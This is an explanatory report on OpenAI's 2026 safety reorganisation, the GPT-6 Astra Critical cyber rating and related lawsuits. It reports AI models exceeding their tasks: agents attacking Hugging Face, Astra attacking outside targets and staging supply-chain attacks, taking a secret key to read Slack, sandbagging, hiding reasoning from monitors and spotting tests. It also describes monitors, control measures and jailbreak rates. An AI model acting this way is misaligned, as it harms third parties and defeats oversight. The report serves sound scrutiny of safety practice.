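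## The reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams, July to November 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the week it released GPT-5.6. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving, and the company put all its safety teams under a research executive. By mid-August Scandinaro had stepped down as head of Preparedness, and OpenAI was disputing a report that the team no longer existed. In the autumn the company's nonprofit parent appointed a director who thought the AI industry was not on track to reduce its risks to an acceptable level. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers and agreed to let outside assessors work in its offices.

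### The July restructuring

Maxwell Zeff first reported the change in Wired on July 10, after seeing the memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen announced it. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who led work on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. OpenAI was still looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke, according to The Next Web.

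Chen told staff that OpenAI was reorganising the teams because it was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Zeff, he added that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

What a safety team can do depends on when it gets involved. A team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can ask for a delay or add a classifier, but it cannot change how the model learned. In 2025, someone who understood sycophancy and had a say in choosing GPT-4o's rewards might have prevented the flattering update, while the people who tried the finished model could only report that it felt off.

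Chen had sent his memo before the agents first broke into Hugging Face on July 11, so the restructuring was not a response to the break-in. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

Other safety leaders left at about the same time. In the same week as Heidecke, who headed the department that built OpenAI's safeguards, Joshua Achiam told colleagues that he would leave. OpenAI had closed his Mission Alignment team in February after 16 months. Sandhini Agarwal, who in 2025 had chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the committee that judged the safeguards, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had gone by mid-August, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios's sources described the summer's departures as an overdue clear-out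 of leaders who had underperformed. Those leaving also included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the remark doesn't explain why any particular safety leader left.

### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, about ten days after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, and one person was responsible for biological risk and another for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, according to TNW's account of the report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", in a statement quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

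OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article, noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

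Both sides accept that the work continued and that different people led the work on different subjects. In the remarks TNW published, OpenAI did not dispute that Scandinaro had moved to another job. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing the work still form a team.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as breaking up a team. Suppose twelve people tested models for dangerous abilities under one manager in June. In August they report in groups of four to separate leads for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but all twelve still meet on Mondays and call themselves Preparedness. A newspaper's report that the company had broken up the team and the company's denial could then both be fair.

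Later evidence gives OpenAI's version some support. In the system card for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI again measured its models against the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, though neither side had claimed that this work stopped. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which was online in mid-October, is more useful evidence. It describes a Preparedness team within Safety Systems that is hiring and maintains the framework. The advertisement is undated, and OpenAI may have reused an old description, but a company that had abolished a team would have little reason to recruit for it.

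The team in this advertisement differs somewhat from the one OpenAI asked Scandinaro to lead. In the December 2025 listing, OpenAI gave hacking and biology as examples of the risks the head would oversee. In the newer one, it mentions neither and describes measuring what models can do, keeping safeguards against misaligned models on schedule, and setting targets for other staff to help meet. The difference may only reflect the duties of this particular job. It would also fit a team that looks after the framework and works on misalignment while other groups handle computer security and biology.

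On this evidence, a group called Preparedness probably still exists, but it appears to no longer have its own head in charge of all the Tracked Categories.

### Scandinaro's move and the empty title

OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness on July 11, when Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* mentioned the post. By mid-August, TNW reported, Scandinaro was working on the implications of recursive self-improvement. He had gone from overseeing all three Tracked Categories to studying one of them. TNW described the new role as narrower and, by most accounts, harder.

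OpenAI had already partly automated its own research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. OpenAI had also met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wanted an automated researcher that could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. That goal is close to the framework's definition of Critical capability in self-improvement. Scandinaro's new subject is important because someone has to work out what safeguards that level needs.

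According to the October advertisement, the new researchers would develop ways to monitor models more capable than the people overseeing them, and automated methods of searching large amounts of real use for the worst misbehaviour. They would also test whether the monitoring itself can be trusted, since a model might learn to hide its intentions. In addition, they would track how far AI has taken over the work of OpenAI's technical staff and build prototype tools to check whether developers are keeping to any future safety agreement. OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000 a year, plus equity.

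It is unclear whether anyone now holds the title of Head of Preparedness. In the August statement, OpenAI's spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" and mentioned nobody between her and the three research leaders. If the post is empty, the most junior person responsible for all three categories is Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems. OpenAI had a similar arrangement under Heidecke for most of 2025, before it decided that it needed a Head of Preparedness.

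### Safety staff inside research or apart from it

The argument for integration is that people who work beside the engineers see problems sooner and can fix them. TNW pointed out that warnings filed with a central risk team can end up ignored, and that many security organisations have therefore moved specialists into product teams.

Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team that reports to a research executive has less power to delay or block a product. Chen and Glaese are responsible for both producing new models and making them safe, and a manager with both duties may settle a conflict between those duties before anyone outside research hears of it. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to The Next Web, Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business.

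Dividing the work by subject creates a different problem. Suppose a new model is fairly good at hacking, can work alone for several days, and sometimes goes beyond its instructions. Three specialists might each report a tolerable result in their own area. Only someone who reads all three reports would notice that the model might break into another company's network while trying to finish a task.

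The best support for integration is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20. During limited use inside the company, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Before restoring limited access, it improved the model's alignment, began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as single steps, and gave users more control. People who could change the model acted on problems found by the people using it. But most of this presumably happened before Glaese's new organisation had taken shape, so OpenAI could already work this way under the old structure.

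The Hugging Face incident is a counterexample, because OpenAI staff noticed warning signs weeks beforehand but nobody reported them to anyone who would stop the tests. Placing more safety staff near the models would not fix this unless those staff also had the authority to stop a test, or a quick way to reach someone who did.

The older structure did not prevent the attack either, although Preparedness had its own head at the time. But the team was never very independent, so its record is weak evidence of how an independent team would have performed.

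OpenAI did show restraint after the change. In August it said it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and it slowed work on a model that had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. TNW noted that this caution came just after the company had split up the team most associated with producing it, but accepted that the timing proves nothing. OpenAI had not said who made the decision. The pause is weak evidence for the new structure because it followed a public attack by OpenAI's own agents, and the company would probably have been careful then under any structure. Stronger evidence would be safety staff stopping a popular product when there had been no scandal.

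The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could put specialists beside the engineers and still have one person, with no product to launch, read all their results together. Chen's reason for the July change was that coordinating safety had become harder. Specialists in each subject help with the detail but create more coordination work, which OpenAI had hired the Head of Preparedness to do.

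### Paul Christiano joins the board

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits outside this chain of managers. On September 9 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, as TechCrunch recounted.

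In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI in the very near term. He argues that if AI could do all the work of AI research, each improvement would make the automated researchers better or more numerous, and they would then produce further improvements. He thinks a strong enough loop could bring more progress in algorithms in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade.

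Christiano's second concern was that developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power, weaken human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical. Very rapid progress would make such aims harder to correct and the consequences of failure worse.

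He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers were his personal belief and did not come from a precise model. They imply that he expects the annual risk to rise, because if the first year passes safely, the next two carry a combined risk of about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year.

Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that developers could do much on their own, including slowing down when necessary. The committee gains a member who understands the technical questions and is willing to make that case publicly.

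He also wanted outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee he joined is hard to judge that way. TechCrunch reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and a year earlier he had declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power over releases. Directors also learn about most problems from the company's staff, so they depend on employees being willing to speak up.

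### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three researchers published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

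On October 9, OpenAI used X to defend firing the three researchers, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company wrote that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

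Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, but received no further details. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

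These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A researcher whose job includes talking to METR can still send it a document that company policy forbids him to share. Without knowing what the policy said and what the researchers sent, outsiders cannot tell whether this was a serious breach, an honest misunderstanding about what METR was allowed to see, or a pretext. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so OpenAI was evidently not trying to keep the whole affair from outside investigators, but there may still have been a dispute over how much they should learn, or how.

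The researchers had another complaint, which applies whoever is right. They feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, and may have fewer of them. OpenAI could ease that fear by publishing its rules on what staff may share with evaluators, without discussing the three individuals. Since July it has had a particular reason to do so, because an organisation that spreads safety staff among its research teams needs them to object when their own managers are in a hurry.

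### The embedded assessors

In their letter the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors into the company. Altman had made that promise on September 12, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, and had spoken of giving them "employee level" access. On November 16 OpenAI named its first four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

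An embedded assessor works inside the developer's organisation and can examine how the developer trains, tests and uses a model, as well as the finished product. OpenAI's rules for the scheme cover each project's scope, dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

Apollo Research's project is the longer of the two whose length is public. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on them. For example, a model that helps prepare training data for its successor might slip in examples that teach the successor to ignore a monitor. The team will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff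 use the models, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the team asks for the records of a training run and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusions do not cover that run, so a report that finds no problems will not look more complete than it is.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week on-site review of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training. The reviewers want to know how well these tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. They will report to both OpenAI and the public.

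NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the scheme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Altman said on the day of the announcement that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and was glad that the company had started without being forced to. But he wrote that the pilot did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

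The criticism is fair, and the summer's events show why the level of access matters. A reviewer limited to the later alignment tests would probably have missed the agents' messages that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's team, which will examine how models behave during evaluations and internal use, might have seen them, but only if the agreed scope included the relevant records. An employee who heard about the messages could have looked at them directly.

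The two projects also focus on whether models are trustworthy, and do not directly address how much a model could help a criminal with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They cannot replace someone inside OpenAI who considers all these risks together. If both teams started in mid-November, Transluce will finish around the new year and Apollo in March 2027.

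## The first model at the Critical cyber threshold, August to December 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in the unfinished model, which it had concluded the night before. It confirmed the finding on September 1 and released Astra to the public on September 3.

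The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it also requires them during development. OpenAI therefore had to find out what Astra could do, protect its research from the model, and decide whether the public version was safe enough to release.

### The evidence for a Critical finding

OpenAI's best-known result came from ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has five attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. One complete success earns full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

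OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. The company therefore built an internal version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, too late to have been in Astra's training data.

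Astra scored 39.0% on this newer set, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog of noze, which took the gap between the two scores as a sign that the public test was exhausted. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since OpenAI describes the newer result as the rate at which Astra got its own code to run, while ExploitBench also gives marks for partial progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, did much worse on the same flaws.

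While working on the internal set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. These are better evidence than either score, because the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

The company then had its own security experts supervise Astra as it attacked two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, the usual tools, access to the web and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work.

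After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked it to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack let Astra run commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because some computers might still be running unpatched versions.

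OpenAI and the security firm Irregular also ran several broader tests.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code | 99.2%, with four attempts | 68.7%, with four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 targets | 1 of 22 |
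| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach a set goal against real, current software and devices | 86 of 226 challenges | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out a long attack with several stages | 59% average success | 27% average success |

Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. In the FrontierCyber tests, Astra found a flaw in a common database system that let it run commands on the server, and another in an up-to-date phone that let an app alter text messages it was only supposed to read.

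Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Astra did break into a browser's code engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. The firm concluded that criminals using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

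This matters because both of the framework's definitions of Critical refer to hardened targets, and the first requires success against "many" of them. In OpenAI's favour, its experts saw Astra defeat two such targets. The set-up may explain why Irregular's result was different, since few testers would let 64 copies of a model work on one browser for 41 hours. But OpenAI describes only those two successes in any detail, and two seems too few to count as "many".

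OpenAI rated Astra Critical, though it could have used that doubt to rate the model High and saved a good deal of money. A cautious reading of the evidence supports the stricter label, because a determined, well-funded attacker could copy the 64-agent set-up, and OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Astra stayed below Critical in the other two Tracked Categories. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and found that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

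### The pause and the new controls

OpenAI had begun slowing down before it reached any conclusion about Astra. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

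In response to the August 7 finding, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It kept its largest planned training run, for a future version of Astra, on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1.

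OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring, which had focused on its largest training runs and its staff's use of agents, leaving some tests unwatched. Under the new system, classifiers check a model's internal signals at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which review the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched.

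OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore have close to an hour before anyone stops it. That is far better than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack, but software this fast can do a lot in an hour.

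Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Its competitor Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's capacity to control it, but dropped the promise in February, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also noted that neither company was stopping.

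It is unclear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. OpenAI halted some work on Astra and let the rest continue under the new controls. That is consistent with the rule for Critical models if those controls were the safeguards it had to specify before continuing development. The company had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it had not done so when it confirmed that Astra was one. Within the same few weeks, OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for this level and concluded that it had met it. Its full assessment is in an internal Safeguards Report.

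### Safeguards on the public model

OpenAI planned for two dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack hardened systems, for example to disrupt a power grid or steal billions of dollars from banks. Astra might also attack somebody without being asked.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks by criminals. In a test of hostile requests about computer security, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10).

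The public model has other protections besides refusals. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers and account monitoring, and it also applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. Four outside firms attacked the model with these protections in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which had access to the model's private reasoning, did find new jailbreaks, and the company says it has added measures against them.

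OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's most advanced security skills. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a level of its trusted-access scheme for defenders. In OpenAI's test of writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

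Defenders also need this kind of proof to decide which reported flaws to repair first. OpenAI accepted that its limits would delay some legitimate security work and might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, defended the trade-off in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, saying that without proper safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective".

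To reduce the second danger, OpenAI relied mainly on training Astra to stay within its instructions. It tested the training with very hard hacking tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Each task included a separate system that held the answer but that the model was not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on that system in 55.4% of its runs, and Astra never did.

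Astra also did better than Sol on a replay of ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to agents and simulated the next step with each model. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

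As a backup, OpenAI began monitoring the public's use of Astra for signs that the model was acting against its user's wishes. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions as the model works, and can pause or end a conversation. The model can act before the monitor has checked the action, so OpenAI warned that harm could occur before the monitor intervened.

### Whether the safeguards justified the release

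OpenAI argued on September 1 that these measures reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet the framework's standard. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

The argument is fairly convincing when applied to criminals. An ordinary user who wants a new exploit has to get past the model's refusals and several layers of classifiers, and then avoid losing the account. The outside firms knew more about the safeguards than a criminal would and still found no serious jailbreak. A well-funded group might eventually succeed, or take over a trusted defender's account, which OpenAI lists among the threats it considered. But it would need the model's help over many steps, and each step gives OpenAI another chance to notice.

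OpenAI's safety case is weaker for harm that Astra might do unprompted. OpenAI cannot use two of the arguments that the framework accepts here. Astra's Critical rating rules out the claim that the model cannot act alone, and because Astra can browse the web, OpenAI cannot claim that it has no way to reach the outside world. The remaining arguments rest on the model's values, its obedience and OpenAI's oversight, and the system card contains unfavorable evidence about all three.

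The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the task and attacked outside targets. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented false identities, and made legitimate contributions first to win the maintainers' trust. When the institute's instructions explicitly ruled out internet use, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

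In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding found something "unintentionally comical" in OpenAI's presentation of Astra as the better-behaved of its two models. The fall from 60 runs to two suggests that Astra usually follows a clear rule. But users seldom think to forbid everything they would object to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without permission.

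The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had identified the targets as fake, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The same doubt applies to Astra's favourable results. Apollo Research had three days to test the model and found that it falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in roughly 40% to 50% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it could reason, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

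OpenAI's oversight depends partly on reading Astra's reasoning, which the company found harder than with earlier models. Astra often writes down less of its reasoning and can do more without writing anything. It also has more control over what it writes. When told to shape its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

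In another experiment, OpenAI told both models to score badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught almost all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This affects more than the public release, because OpenAI uses low scores to decide that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's finding that Astra is not High in AI self-improvement assumes that the model tried to do well on the tests. Nothing in the system card suggests that Astra underperforms unless told to, and monitors that could see its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage OpenAI asked it to attempt. But a deliberately wrong test answer involves no suspicious action for monitors to detect.

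OpenAI acknowledged the problem, but said that most of these results came from instructing the model to hide, and that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within limits without such instructions. It also said it would not accept a further loss of visibility "beyond a limit", but did not specify the limit.

OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than the model it replaced, but much less that it behaved well enough given its greater abilities. The framework sets no figure for how much misbehaviour is acceptable. In April 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called the standard for High models "super vague", and OpenAI used the same wording, "sufficiently minimize", for a more dangerous model. If OpenAI had published its limits in advance, it could have shown that a 12% rate of unauthorised attacks in one simulated test was acceptable, or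 held the model back.

The timing also left little room for outside scrutiny. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement that it had reached the Critical threshold, and published the system card the same day as the release. By September 29, OpenAI was also using Astra to run "dots", agents that are always on. Agents that work for long periods without supervision depend especially heavily on the monitoring that OpenAI had found to be weakening.

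### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

On December 1 the AI Security Institute published a test of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Most such networks contain flaws planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted route in, and the institute had reviewed its design for security as a careful company might (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

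GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that the original Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row would be fairly unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

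The test made the attack easier because the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. Thesis9 was right to warn that somebody with the public version could not simply point it at a real company and get in. A real defender might notice an intruder within five hours, although Hugging Face's experience in July shows that detection can take days.

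Even so, the result adds evidence that OpenAI had not provided. In September the company had shown that Astra could break individual hardened products, which bears on the framework's first definition of Critical. Zero Energy tested whether a model could plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-designed network, which is close to the second definition. The test also came from a government body rather than the company selling the model.

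The result also shows how much depends on the safeguards. With them off, a break-in cost less than a tank of fuel. Anyone who stole the model's weights, or found a jailbreak that worked for hours at a time, would have much the same ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

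### The promised revision of the framework

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it needed a broader approach that would build on and extend beyond the Preparedness Framework. Its reasons were that the framework had to cover training as well as release, bringing together monitoring, alignment and security, and had to reflect what future models could do and the settings in which they would work. Axios reported that chief scientist Jakob Pachocki told reporters that day that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency".

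The existing framework was not enough because most of its safeguards depend on which threshold a model has reached in testing, and in July the testing caused the harm before anyone had decided whether the model was Critical. A revised framework would need rules for the testing, such as requiring containment for the next higher level until the results are in.

The framework would also need to cover in more detail how a model tends to behave. OpenAI now says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour at every stage of training. Astra's release depended heavily on such evidence, but the framework has no threshold for it.

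OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. When it released Astra, it still used the two definitions of Critical from April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called that version a "living document", so a revision would not be unusual, but OpenAI has now released at least two models that make one necessary.

The closest substitute is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 post that describes the company's safeguards in research, internal use and public release. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training now takes place in environments cut off from the internet, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The 35 seconds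 do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act.

These are improvements on what OpenAI had in July. But a description of current practice is easier to change than a framework, and it does not specify what result would stop the next model.

### Altman's warning a year later

When Altman advertised the Head of Preparedness post in December 2025, he wrote that models were "beginning to find critical vulnerabilities". The best public example was the work on React, in which the model depended on a security engineer's guidance. Eight months later, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal without suggesting how to reach it, and the model broke the security of a browser and an operating system. OpenAI has since retired the capture-the-flag puzzles on which it based its December 2025 warning, because its models now solve them too easily for the results to be useful.

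Altman had also hoped to put defenders ahead by making all systems more secure. OpenAI has done some of this. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders most of what the public version withholds, and after its experiments the company had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found. But Astra took less than 12 hours to take control of the operating system, and the people who maintain such software need far longer to test a patch and install it on every machine.

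Altman had described the problem as one of human attackers and defenders. By the time OpenAI released Astra, the company was also designing safeguards against attacks by the model itself, which Altman's sentence about vulnerabilities had not mentioned.

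## What became of the mental-health warning in 2026

Altman's other warning in December 2025 was about users' mental health. ChatGPT handled people in obvious crisis better in 2026 than in 2025, but families and users kept suing OpenAI. The company withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many of the early complaints, and began publishing separate safety scores for teenagers. It did not make mental health a Tracked Category, and in August it released an update that did significantly worse on a self-harm test than the model it replaced.

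### The lawsuits

The Raine family's suit was still under way in San Francisco in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, and no court had yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death.

The Connecticut killing led to an early ruling on procedure. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued in state court, and his estate then sued in federal court. In March the defendants asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a state court that is hearing a parallel dispute.

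In April, Seeborg refused to halt the federal case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He acknowledged that it overlaps with the state case, since both estates allege defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, among other claims. But he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported.

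He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame. OpenAI must now defend the same product against two estates in two courts, which could reach different conclusions. Adams took no part in the conversations at issue, so her estate can present her simply as a victim, while Soelberg's estate has to argue that a man who killed his mother was himself harmed by the product.

More suits followed.

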